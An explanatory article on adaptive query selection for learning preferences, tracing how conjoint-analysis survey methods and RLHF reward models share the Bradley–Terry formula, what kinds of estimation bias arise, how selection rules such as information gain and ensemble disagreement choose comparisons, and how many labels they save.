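# Adaptive query selection and bias in reward models

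## Learning preferences from comparisons, and what bias means

A reward model is a statistical model that scores an AI system's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, so that the ones people prefer get higher scores. Developers fit it to comparisons in which a person, the labeller, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Each question put to a labeller, usually "which of these two is better?", is called a query. Labellers' time is expensive, and developers can try to save some of it through adaptive selection, which means choosing each new query based on the answers so far. Machine learning researchers call this active learning. Market researchers have chosen survey questions this way since the late 1970s, and from the 1990s they argued over whether it distorts the preferences they were trying to measure. Their debate is relevant to reward models because the two fields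 use nearly the same mathematics.

### Utilities and partworths

Market researchers use conjoint analysis, a family of survey techniques for measuring how buyers trade one product feature against another. It came out of mathematical psychology. Paul Green and V. R. Rao described its possible uses in marketing in a 1971 article, which Green (1986) revisits in *This Week's Citation Classic*. Green and Srinivasan write in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* that it has drawn considerable attention from academics and industry since the early 1970s.

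Utility is a number for how much a person values an option. In conjoint analysis, market researchers usually treat a product's utility as a sum of partworths, one for each feature. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, use the example of a laptop bag with nine features that are either present or absent, plus a price of 100 or 70 dollars. For their imaginary buyers, having a handle contributes +5 points and lacking one contributes −5, so adding a handle is worth 10 points. Lowering the price by 30 dollars is worth 20 points, so the handle is worth 15 dollars to these buyers. A manufacturer who can add one for 12 dollars should do so. If a survey wrongly estimated the handle's value at 7 points, it would appear to be worth only 10.50 dollars, and the manufacturer would leave it off.

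Suppose one of these buyers is asked to compare a bag with a handle at 100 dollars and an otherwise identical bag without one at 70. The cheaper bag is ahead by 20 − 10 = 10 points. A metric answer states how much better one option is on a numerical scale, so the buyer might reply 12 or 7, which is the true 10 plus some error. A choice answer states only which bag the buyer prefers. It gives less information, since "the cheaper bag" could mean a lead of 1 point or 50, but people don't have to use a scale consistently. This distinction matters because the bias that Hauser and Toubia reported arose with metric answers, while reward models mostly learn from choices.

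### Reward models and human feedback

For chatbots, the reward model is one part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers first take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers with a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to judge two answers than to write an ideal one.

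Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so it would be worth checking a recent source. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer. It is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and a single comparison doesn't show which of these properties the labeller liked. Only further comparisons that separate these properties can show that, so what the developer learns depends heavily on which comparisons they ask for.

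A reward model uses a long vector of numbers instead of a list of bag features. A language model computes this vector, which Liu and colleagues write as φ(x, y), from the request x and the answer y. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, η·φ(x, y), and the weights η correspond to the partworths. The entries are unlabeled, unlike the bag's ten named features, and there are 768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3. In practice, developers often take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons, so the features change during training along with the weights.

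Developers still use human comparisons for their newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers who help improve its models. Some RLHF is also loosely adaptive, even when nobody chooses queries for how informative they are. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaplan, 2022) describes updating the reward model and the chatbot about once a week with fresh feedback. On such a schedule, labellers judge answers from a chatbot that earlier labels helped train.

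### The shared formula

People do not always answer the same question in the same way. Random utility models allow for this by adding noise to each option's utility. In the derivation that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a person perceives the utility u(A) plus one random error, and u(B) plus another, and picks the option with the larger total. Option A wins whenever B's error exceeds A's by less than u(A) − u(B). If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the difference between them follows the logistic distribution. The probability of each choice then has a simple form:

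P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = u(A) − u(B)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which economists call the logit model. Zeng and colleagues trace early uses of such models to experiments on how people tell sensations apart and studies of how city dwellers choose their transport.

In the bag example, if 10 points on the survey's scale equal one unit of utility in the formula, the cheaper bag has 1 more unit of utility than the other. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that a buyer of this kind takes the cheaper bag is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The same calculation applies to a chatbot. If a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer −0.5, the difference is 2, and the predicted probability that the Ramaphosa answer is preferred is 88 per cent. Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 would yield the same probability. Comparisons provide information only about differences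 in utility, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Metric answers need a different noise model, usually the same difference d plus an error that averages zero.

The formula is a fairly strong assumption about people. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, the two leads in reward add up to 2, so A has to beat C 88 per cent of the time. Real labellers may not follow this pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) concludes that two of the formula's assumptions fail in practice. The first is that preferences depend only on differences in reward, and the second is that they are transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. The formula also doesn't allow for labellers with different tastes. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) applies a wider set of choice models from economics, marketing and operations research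 to the training of language models, including models of how people rank several answers at once. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces how people answer.

Ordinary reward modelling also leaves out strength of preference, since the labels record only the winner. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries to recover some of it from how long labellers take to respond. In the Bradley–Terry model, strength appears only indirectly, in how often similar comparisons have the same result.

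### Four ways to fit the utilities

Least squares suits metric answers. It selects the partworths for which the squared gaps between the predicted and the stated differences add up to the smallest total. Write the questions as a table X with one row per question, the true partworths as w, and the errors in the answers as ε. The estimate then equals

w + (X′X)⁻¹X′ε

If the researcher fixes X in advance and the errors average zero, the second term also averages zero, so the estimate is right on average. Under adaptive selection, errors in early answers affect the later rows of X. X and ε are then not independent, so the usual proof no longer applies. The estimate may still be right on average, but showing that requires a different proof.

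Maximum likelihood is the standard method for estimating utilities from choices and for fitting reward models. It picks the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If 100 buyers with the same tastes compare the two bags and 73 take the cheaper one, its estimated lead in utility is ln(73/27) = 0.99, close to the true value of 1. With many features, the calculation becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

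Hierarchical Bayes is a method for surveys in which many people each give a few answers. It treats each person's partworths as a draw from a population and estimates the population and the individuals together. Each person's estimate falls between the value suggested by their own answers and the population mean, and is closer to the mean when the answers are few or noisy. If a buyer's answers suggest the handle is worth 20 points, the population mean is 10 and the two figures are equally precise, the estimate is 15. Market researchers call this pull towards the mean shrinkage.

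Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In theory, the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF has an exact solution, in which the starting model's probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(r/τ) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the reward and τ is the weight of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Solving for r gives τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when two answers respond to the same request, so developers can put the log-ratios, multiplied by τ, into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of utilities and fit the language model itself by maximum likelihood. Suppose τ is 0.5, and training makes the preferred answer e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as before and divides the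 probability of the other answer by e. The preferred answer's implied lead is 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, and the predicted preference is again 73 per cent. As Liu and colleagues point out, the method still relies on the logistic formula and on the assumption that one number captures the worth of an answer. Distorted comparisons will also affect a chatbot trained in this way, and developers have no separate reward model to inspect.

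### What "bias" can mean

In statistics, bias is systematic error, as opposed to random error. Papers on adaptive selection use the word for several problems with different causes and solutions.

In the textbook sense, bias is the difference between the true value and the average estimate over many samples of the same size. If only ten buyers choose between the two bags, and the true lead is still 1, seven votes for the cheaper bag give an estimate of 0.85, eight give 1.39 and nine give 2.20, so each extra vote raises the estimate by more than the one before. In about 4 per cent of such samples all ten buyers agree, and maximum likelihood has no finite answer. The estimates from the remaining samples average 1.04, slightly above the true lead. This error disappears as the number of buyers grows, and it does not depend on how the questions were chosen. Adaptive selection can add another error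 in small samples, called endogeneity bias, because later questions depend on the noise in earlier answers. Hauser and Toubia expected this error to vanish too once a respondent had answered every possible question.

Other errors remain no matter how much data we collect. Suppose buyers want a handle on a large bag but don't care about one on a small bag. A model that only adds up partworths can't represent this difference, because it gives the handle the same value on every bag. That value will be too low for large bags and too high for small ones. The model is misspecified, so more answers make its estimate more precise without correcting it.

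The wrong value the model learns depends on which bags are in the survey. If most were large, the model will predict well for large bags and badly for small ones, so it will work poorly for a firm that sells mainly small ones. A model's target distribution is the range of cases on which it will be used. Active learning bias is the lasting loss of accuracy on the target distribution caused by fitting a misspecified model to unrepresentative queries, and adaptive selection makes queries unrepresentative on purpose. The same survey would do no lasting harm to a correctly specified model, provided every feature still varied enough to measure, because a single set of partworths would be right for all bags.

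A pooled estimate depends on whose answers go into it. Suppose half the buyers value the handle at 4 points and half at 16, for a mean of 10. If the procedure asks the first half three times as many handle questions, a pooled least-squares estimate will be 7, even if every answer is accurate, and at 7 the manufacturer leaves the handle off. Respondent-selection bias is this kind of error in pooled estimates, which arises because people with different preferences get different questions. Reward models usually pool their labellers, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring the differences among them can bias the reward. They also ask whether a pooled reward should estimate an average utility, the utility of some subgroup or something else, and until that is decided it is hard to say whether 7 is an error.

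The choice of questions can also change the answers. A buyer who sees one nearly equal pair after another may begin to report small differences as large ones. Hauser and Toubia cite a 1991 hypothesis by Green, Krieger and Agarwal that people try to use the full range of a response scale. No estimator can correct this by itself, because the recorded answers no longer match the buyer's preferences.

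A method can have one of these problems without the others. A survey of a single person may have endogeneity bias but cannot have respondent-selection bias. Hierarchical Bayes deliberately moves individual estimates towards the mean, but its population averages were unbiased in Hauser and Toubia's simulations with fixed, balanced sets of questions. Hauser and Toubia also separated two of the errors by keeping a set of adaptively chosen questions and simulating new answers to them. When they simulated new response errors, endogeneity bias disappeared and respondent-selection bias remained. When they simulated new tastes but kept the original response errors, respondent-selection bias disappeared and endogeneity bias remained.

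How much bias matters depends on how the estimates are used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an economic tradition whose central task is to understand the world with a reinforcement learning tradition whose task is to act in it. A market researcher delivers the partworths themselves, so estimating a handle's value at 7 points when it is 10 is a failure. A developer cares about the behaviour a reward model produces and little about its individual weights. Some errors are therefore harmless, but an error can preserve the ranking of answers and still change behaviour. For example, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for straying, because the training stage depends on r/τ.

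The natural comparison for adaptive selection is a random baseline, the same learner trained on the same number of randomly chosen queries. Most such comparisons measure how many labels the adaptive method saves, but they can also show whether the method changes what the model learns.

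## How adaptive methods choose the next query

Nearly all adaptive methods use the same loop. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons collected so far, scores every candidate query, sends the highest-scoring one to a labeller, adds the answer to the data and refits the model. The loop stops when the labelling budget runs out. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares eight versions of this loop that differ only in the scoring rule.

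For a chatbot, the developer must first generate the candidates. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 language models to answer each request, which gives 435 possible pairs of answers. A reward model predicts each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. The scoring rule selects one pair, and a judge picks the better answer. In the experiments, the judge is another language model standing in for a human labeller.

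The loop optimizes only the next query, because finding the best whole sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a paper on teaching robots, gives a guarantee for this shortcut under one common rule, information gain. If the queries come from a finite list, the one-step method gets at least 63 per cent of the information in the best possible sequence of the same length, and at least 95 per cent of that amount if it asks three times as many queries.

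Refitting a large model after every answer is slow, so developers usually send out queries in batches. A batch of the highest-scoring queries may contain many near-duplicates, because similar queries get similar scores. To avoid this, *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the high-scoring queries into clusters and keeps one from each.

### Utility balance

The oldest rule in this family comes from Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a commercial survey program. *History of ACA* (Johnson, 2001) traces its origins to 1969, when Johnson worked for the research firm Market Facts and a maker of durable goods brought him a problem that existing methods couldn't handle. In 1977, a study for the US Department of Defense asked about 1,300 young men what would make a military career attractive, using 12 features with 38 levels in total. They answered at terminals connected by telephone to a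 central computer, and both the calls and the computer time were expensive. According to Sawtooth Software's *The ACA/Web v6.0 Technical Paper* (2007), the resulting need to learn as much as possible from a short interview led to the line of questioning behind ACA, which became the most widely used conjoint software of the 1990s.

An ACA interview begins with ratings. The respondent rates the levels of each feature and says how much the difference between the best and the worst level matters, and the software turns these ratings into rough partworths. It then shows pairs of products and asks which one the respondent prefers and by how much, so the answers are metric. After each answer it updates the partworths and looks for the pair with the smallest value of

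|û(A) − û(B)|

where û is the current estimate of a product's utility. This is utility balance.

Sawtooth Software's *Choosing the Next Paired-Comparison Question* explains how ACA chooses a pair without searching all the possible ones. ACA first picks features that have seldom appeared together, then levels of those features that it has seldom paired, and only then looks for balance among the ways of combining them. Two features allow two combinations, and five allow 16. Suppose ACA has picked the handle and the price of the laptop bag, and has correctly estimated that the handle is worth 10 points to the buyer and the lower price 20. It can offer a bag with a handle at 100 dollars against one without at 70, which gives the cheaper bag a lead of 10 points, or a bag with a handle at 70 dollars against one without at 100, which gives the cheaper bag a lead of 30. ACA asks the first question.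 In the second, one bag is better on both features, so the researcher already knows which one the buyer will prefer.

### Cutting the space of possible partworths

In 2003 and 2004, Toubia, Hauser and colleagues published a geometric alternative. They treated a buyer's partworths as a point in a space with one axis per feature. Each answer rules out part of that space and leaves a polyhedron, a solid with flat sides. Their polyhedral methods find the centre of this region, approximate its shape with an ellipsoid, and choose a question that cuts across the longest axis near the centre. Each answer then removes about half of the region and narrows it in the direction where the researcher knows least.

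Suppose the handle and the 30-dollar discount could each be worth anything from 0 to 40 points, so that the possible values form a square. If a buyer prefers the cheaper bag without a handle, the discount must be worth more than the handle, which rules out half of the square. The researcher can then halve the discount to 15 dollars. If points are proportional to dollars, either answer rules out half of the remaining triangle. But the imaginary buyers value the handle at exactly 15 dollars, so they are equally likely to give either answer. If they slightly preferred one option, a careless answer would permanently rule out their true partworths, so strict cuts need some allowance for error.

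Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues brought a probabilistic version of this idea to robotics in 2017. Their learner keeps a large sample of possible reward functions and gives less weight to those that predicted the person's answers badly. The rule, called volume removal, chooses the query whose answer should remove the most weight. For a choice between two options, the expected loss of weight is

2p̄(1 − p̄)

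where p̄ is the probability that the first option wins, averaged over the sampled reward functions. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p̄ is 0.5.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing a person the same movement twice gets the highest possible score under this rule, because every reward function gives each copy a probability of 0.5. The answer to such a query contains no information. They conclude that the method works in practice only because the numerical search tends to settle on a more useful query. Even then, the questions can be very hard to answer. For example, a robot that is unsure how fast to reach for a plate, within a range of 0 to 10 metres per second, might ask its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

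### D-optimal design

Statisticians have a different way to measure what a question is worth. Let x be the difference between the feature vectors of two options, and p the probability that the first one wins. When a researcher fits a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, the precision of the estimated weights depends on the Fisher information matrix, which is a sum over all the comparisons:

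I = Σ p(1 − p) x x′

A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of this matrix, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. Related designs minimise the average variance of the weights (A-optimality) or the largest variance of any prediction (G-optimality). Shen and colleagues apply this theory, which was already classical by the 1960s, to the last layer of a neural reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features.

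The factor p(1 − p) comes from the choice format. It is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.09 when one option wins 90 per cent of the time, and about 0.01 when it wins 99 per cent of the time. The other factor, x x′, grows with the difference between the options, so D-optimality and utility balance often lead to different queries. If two answers differ by x in a single feature whose weight is 1, the information in the comparison is x²p(1 − p). This is 0 when the answers are identical, 0.20 when x is 1, 0.44 when x is 2.4, and 0.28 when x is 4. The most informative query has a gap of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92 per cent of the time. When options differ in several features, a query can combine large differences with an even choice, as when a much better bag has a much higher price.

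Once some data are in, one more query multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p)v

where v = x′I⁻¹x is the variance of the learner's current estimate of the lead. A query is therefore valuable when the learner is unsure of the lead and the labeller's choice isn't a foregone conclusion.

### When earlier answers matter

With metric answers, the corresponding factor is 1 + v/s², where s² is the variance of the answers' errors. In ordinary linear regression, v depends on which questions the researcher has asked but not on the answers. For example, if a buyer states the value of a handle four times, with errors that have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of her answers has a standard error of 3 points whether that average is 7 or 12. The researcher can therefore work out the most informative sequence of questions before the first interview if the size of the errors is known and the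 same for every question, and if the researcher's initial uncertainty follows a normal distribution.

Choice questions are different because p depends on the utilities, which the researcher can learn only from the answers. If early choices suggest that the cheaper bag's utility is 1 unit higher, repeating that comparison has a weight p(1 − p) of 0.20. If they suggest a difference of 3 units, the weight is 0.05, and the researcher would learn more by narrowing the price gap. Adapting to the answers can therefore make choice questions more informative in a way that isn't possible in the standard metric case.

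Sawtooth Software acknowledged this in its technical paper, which says that a researcher would like to ask the question with the most uncertain answer, but that under least squares earlier answers don't help to identify it. Sawtooth instead applies a rule from choice questions, where it is desirable for the options to be about equally attractive, to ACA's metric scale. Most of the benefits the paper lists concern the interview. Balanced questions give respondents the impression that the system is paying attention and keep answers away from the ends of the scale. They also provide close comparisons in case someone later analyses only the order of preference. None of these benefits makes the least-squares estimates more precise, and Hauser and Toubia had argued two years earlier that the rule biases them.

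### Information gain and the three-pair example

Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. Paninski traces this approach to work by Lindley in 1956 and MacKay in 1992. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. For a choice with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.47 bits for a 90–10 choice. With a sample of plausible reward functions, the information gain of a query is

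H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ)

where pₘ is the probability under reward function m. The first term is the learner's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain if the learner knew the reward function exactly, because people's choices are partly random. Machine learning researchers also call the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

Suppose a learner has four sampled reward functions and three candidate pairs. For pair 1, all four give the first option a 0.5 probability of being preferred. For pair 2, they give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. For pair 3, all four give 0.9. A probability of 0.9 means the first option's reward is 2.2 higher than the second's.

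| Rule | Score | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility balance | distance of p̄ from 0.5 (lowest wins) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 or 2 |
| Volume removal | 2p̄(1 − p̄) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1 or 2 |
| D-optimality | 1 + p̄(1 − p̄)v | 1 | 2.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Information gain | H(p̄) − average H(pₘ), in bits | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 2 |
| Ensemble disagreement | variance of pₘ | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 2 |
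| Largest margin | size of the average lead | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 3 |

The average probability is 0.5 for both pair 1 and pair 2, so utility balance can't separate them. In pair 1, the learner is sure that the options are equally good, so the labeller will in effect choose at random. All four reward functions give the same probability of 0.5, so the answer can't favour any of them. In pair 2, each reward function makes a confident prediction, and half of them are wrong. A single answer will shift most of the learner's belief to the half that predicted it. A reward model that stores only one set of weights has the same problem as utility balance, because an output of 0.5 could mean either a true tie or the learner's own ignorance.

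Statisticians call the randomness in pair 1 aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance in pair 2 epistemic uncertainty. Feng and colleagues criticise PEBBLE, a 2021 method for training simulated robots, for mixing the two. One of its rules selects pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5. This rule did about as well as ensemble disagreement in tests with simulated labellers, but the difficulty of a question doesn't affect a simulated labeller. Feng and colleagues argue that the rule would pick the comparisons that people find hardest. Bıyık and colleagues favour information gain for a similar reason, since its second term penalises questions that a person couldn't answer confidently. They also subtract a penalty for each question, so the robot stops asking when no remaining question is informative enough to outweigh it.

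There is still a case for querying close contests when the goal is to predict the preferred answer in every pair, as it is in Zhao and Jun's *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). An estimated lead between 2 and 6 is enough to identify the winner, while one between −0.5 and 0.5 is not, even though the range is narrower. Their methods therefore consider where the range lies as well as its width. However, their theory assumes that no pair is exactly tied, and a developer who uses the reward model for reinforcement learning also needs the size of the lead. More generally, every version of information gain assumes that the true answer is among the hypotheses the learner is considering, a weakness MacKay warned about in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992).

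### Ensemble disagreement

A neural network has too many weights for exact Bayesian calculations, so researchers often train several networks on the same comparisons and treat them as a sample of plausible reward functions. Paul Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, when they taught simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's comparisons of short video clips. Their rule selected the pairs with the largest variance in the networks' predictions:

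Varₘ[pₘ(A preferred to B)]

Disagreement and information gain give the same result for the three pairs above, but they can differ. Suppose two networks predict 0.45 and 0.55 for one pair, and 0.85 and 0.95 for another. The variances are equal, yet the information gain is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.021 for the second. Answers are less random when the probability is near 0.9, so it is easier to tell which network is right. Feng and colleagues use a simpler measure. They discard every pair for which all the networks predict the same preferred option, then subtract the lowest prediction from the highest.

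In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to choose queries for a language model with nine billion parameters. Training 100 separate reward models of that size would be far too expensive, so the 100 ensemble members share one large network and differ only in small additions on top, which increase the number of parameters by well under 5 per cent. Part of each addition is a random function that stays fixed during training, which helps keep the members' predictions from converging. For each request, the language model writes 16 answers, and the rule picks the pair with the highest variance from the 120 possible pairs. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulates the labeller's choice.

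One example asks whether a comment about the water content of vegetables is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a preference between them would teach the model almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different judgements about the comment.

### Rules that favour answers believed to be good

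A chatbot developer may not need an accurate reward for bad answers that the chatbot will never give. Work on duelling bandits starts from this idea. In a duelling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly compares two options from a list and tries to find the best option in the list, or to avoid wasting comparisons on poor ones.

Double Thompson sampling is a standard method. As *Duel-Evolve* (2026) describes it, the learner calculates the probability that each option is the best and draws two options at random with those probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for option A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. If the learner redraws whenever it draws the same option twice, it compares A with B 67 per cent of the time, A with C 22 per cent, and B with C only 11 per cent, however uncertain it is about B and C.

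Other bandit rules use confidence bounds. Melikidze and colleagues set these bounds a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation above and below an answer's average predicted reward. If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 1.5 and the Zuma answer at −0.5, and each bound is 0.5 away from the estimate, then in the best case the Ramaphosa answer leads by 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3 and wins with a probability of 0.95. In the worst case it leads by 1 and the probability is 0.73. InfoMax chooses the pair with the largest gap between these two probabilities, here 0.22, regardless of which answers are better. MaxMinLCB uses only the worst-case probability. For each answer, it finds the opponent against which that probability is lowest. It then picks the answer for which this lowest probability is highest, and pairs it with that opponent.

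Melikidze and colleagues add two rules for choosing pairs of answers that differ in quality. DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the highest best-case probability, 0.95 in this example. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions, then takes the best answer under one and the worst under the other. Both rules are based on a 2025 hypothesis that language models learn more from the difference between two answers than from the quality of either one. Choosing pairs this way is almost the opposite of utility balance, although the uncertainty in the bounds still allows some exploration.

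*UBP2* (2026) uses a similar optimistic rule for simulated agents, adding the ensemble's standard deviation to its average predicted probability that the first option wins. In the three-pair example, the true tie scores 0.5 and ranks last. The query that would settle a disagreement and the one whose answer is already predictable both score 0.9, so the rule ranks them equally.

### The rules in current use

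Robotics still relies mainly on information gain and disagreement. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call ensemble disagreement the most common uncertainty-based rule for neural reward models and information gain the state of the art for smaller ones. Their method makes information gain practical for neural networks by tracking uncertainty in a small subspace of the weights, from which the learner can draw any number of reward functions with little computation. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, keep the information-gain formula but change the starting beliefs. Their robot first infers which features a person neglected when demonstrating a task, such as how close a coffee cup comes to someone's body. It then starts with no beliefs about those features, which steers the queries towards them.

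Language-model researchers use a wider mix of rules. An influential 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues works with direct preference optimisation. It first looks for requests where the language model's possible answers vary most, measured by their entropy, and then chooses among pairs of answers according to how certain the model is about which is better. Later papers describe the second step in opposite ways. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, and Shen and colleagues also read the method this way. *CoAct* (2026) describes a rule that keeps the pairs about which the model is least certain. In the three-pair example, one version selects pair 3 and the other selects pair 1 or 2, so two experiments on the Muldrew method may be testing nearly opposite rules. Oh and colleagues found that their version had little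 consistent advantage over a random baseline.

D-optimality has also moved into direct preference optimisation. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, treat the language model as its own reward model and replace the feature difference x with a difference between gradients, which show how each answer's reward would change if the model's weights changed slightly. The rule selects the pair with the largest value of

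√(g′V⁻¹g)

where g is the difference between the two gradients and V adds up the products gg′ for the pairs already selected. Pairs that resemble earlier ones therefore score low. The formula has no factor p(1 − p), so it doesn't directly reward close contests, but earlier answers still affect it because training changes the gradients. Lin and colleagues also had to correct an unintended preference in the raw rule. Longer texts tend to have smaller gradients, so the rule would have favoured short answers, and they rescaled every gradient to the same length to prevent this.

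## How many labels adaptive selection saves

Researchers measure label savings by comparing learning curves. If a reward model needs 9,000 randomly chosen comparisons to reach a certain accuracy, but only 6,000 when an adaptive rule chooses them, the rule has saved a third of the labels. Reported savings range from none to about five-sixths, sometimes for similar rules. Much of this range comes from differences in what the rules could choose from and how the researchers scored the results.

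### Surveys checked against real choices

Market researchers could check their estimates against the products people actually took home. *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (Toubia, Simester and colleagues, 2003) first used simulated buyers whose partworths, the values they placed on each product feature, were known. It compared polyhedral questions with random questions, an efficient fixed design and the questions that Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA) would ask, while varying how much tastes differed and how noisy the answers were. In short interviews, polyhedral questions came first or tied for first in every condition. In long interviews, the fixed design sometimes did better, because spreading questions evenly over the features is a handicap only when there are too few questions to cover them.

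The field test involved 330 people and laptop bags of the kind described earlier. After the interview, each person chose a real bag worth about 100 dollars. The results agreed with the simulations and favoured polyhedral questions for predicting both the answers left out of the estimation and the bag each person chose. This is a strong test because the final choice was real and the software had no part in selecting it, but it can miss bias. If a survey overstated every partworth by a fifth, including the value of money, it would still predict the same favourite bag for each person. Hauser and Toubia later found bias in the laptop-bag data.

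Toubia, Hauser and Simester published a version for choice answers in 2004. In their simulations, it had the clearest advantage when tastes differed widely and people answered consistently. If everyone has similar tastes, one good questionnaire will suit them all, and if answers are very noisy, the method adapts the next question mostly to noise.

Later work extended adaptive questions to products that older surveys could hardly handle. Huang and Luo (2016), in *Consumer Preference Elicitation of Complex Products Using Fuzzy Support Vector Machine Active Learning*, studied products with 70 to 100 feature levels, far too many for an ordinary interview. Their method starts from earlier respondents' partworths, refines them after each answer and gives less weight to answers that look like mistakes. Ryan Dew (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Measurement with Unstructured Data*, did not use a list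 of features. His survey shows people clothing, represents each item by a vector computed from its image, and picks the next item based on how uncertain the estimate of that person's tastes is. This is close to reward modelling, since the vector's entries have no names, but Dew estimates a separate utility function for each person.

Asking fewer or better questions does not always shorten the interview. In *Crossing Incentive Alignment and Adaptive Designs in Choice-Based Conjoint*, Sablotny-Wackershäuser and colleagues (2024) ran two laboratory and two online experiments. They compared a standard choice survey with an adaptive one, and hypothetical answers with answers that could have real consequences for the respondent. The adaptive survey with hypothetical answers predicted choices about as well as the standard survey with real consequences. The adaptive survey with real consequences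 gave the best predictions but took the longest. For large samples, the adaptive survey with hypothetical answers was the cheaper way to get information, because researchers have to pay for the real consequences.

### Early results with language models

Researchers first used adaptive selection to train reward models on simulated tasks. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports that Christiano and colleagues' ensemble rule improved efficiency in around three quarters of the robotics tasks and Atari games they tried. Gleave and Irving then applied a similar rule to a language model with 417 million parameters and found that it saved no labels.

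Gleave and Irving tested three selection rules on human comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. The rules were ensemble disagreement, a form of Thompson sampling, and uncertainty sampling, which favours close contests as utility balance does. Each rule was used to reveal the human answers to up to 4,096 of the 92,858 training comparisons, one at a time, with each chosen from 16 drawn at random. Over five training runs, none of the rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection did.

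To find out why, they trained a model on all the human answers, treated its predictions as the truth, and checked whether an ensemble trained on less data disagreed most where it was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. The ensemble's overall probabilities were fairly accurate: pairs it scored at 80 per cent went the predicted way about 80 per cent of the time. But its members' disagreement was a poor guide to which further labels would help. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Another possibility, which would be harder to fix, was that the comparisons in the dataset were about equally informative, in which case no rule could have done much better than choosing pairs at random.

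Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, reused the same human comparisons and blamed near-duplicate queries within batches. When they selected by information gain alone, only about 70 per cent of the requests in a batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term to the score that favours requests unlike those already labelled. Almost every request in its batches was distinct until it began to run out of the roughly 14,000 distinct requests available.

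BAL-PM needed about 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to reach the same quality on held-out Reddit comparisons. On 2,284 comparisons of summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from the training data, it needed about 68 per cent fewer. Plain information gain again showed no benefit on Reddit, although it did help on the news articles. BAL-PM's reduction on Reddit was almost the same, at 31 to 33 per cent, when the underlying language model had 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Varied requests were therefore still needed with a larger model, and plain information gain still did not help on Reddit.

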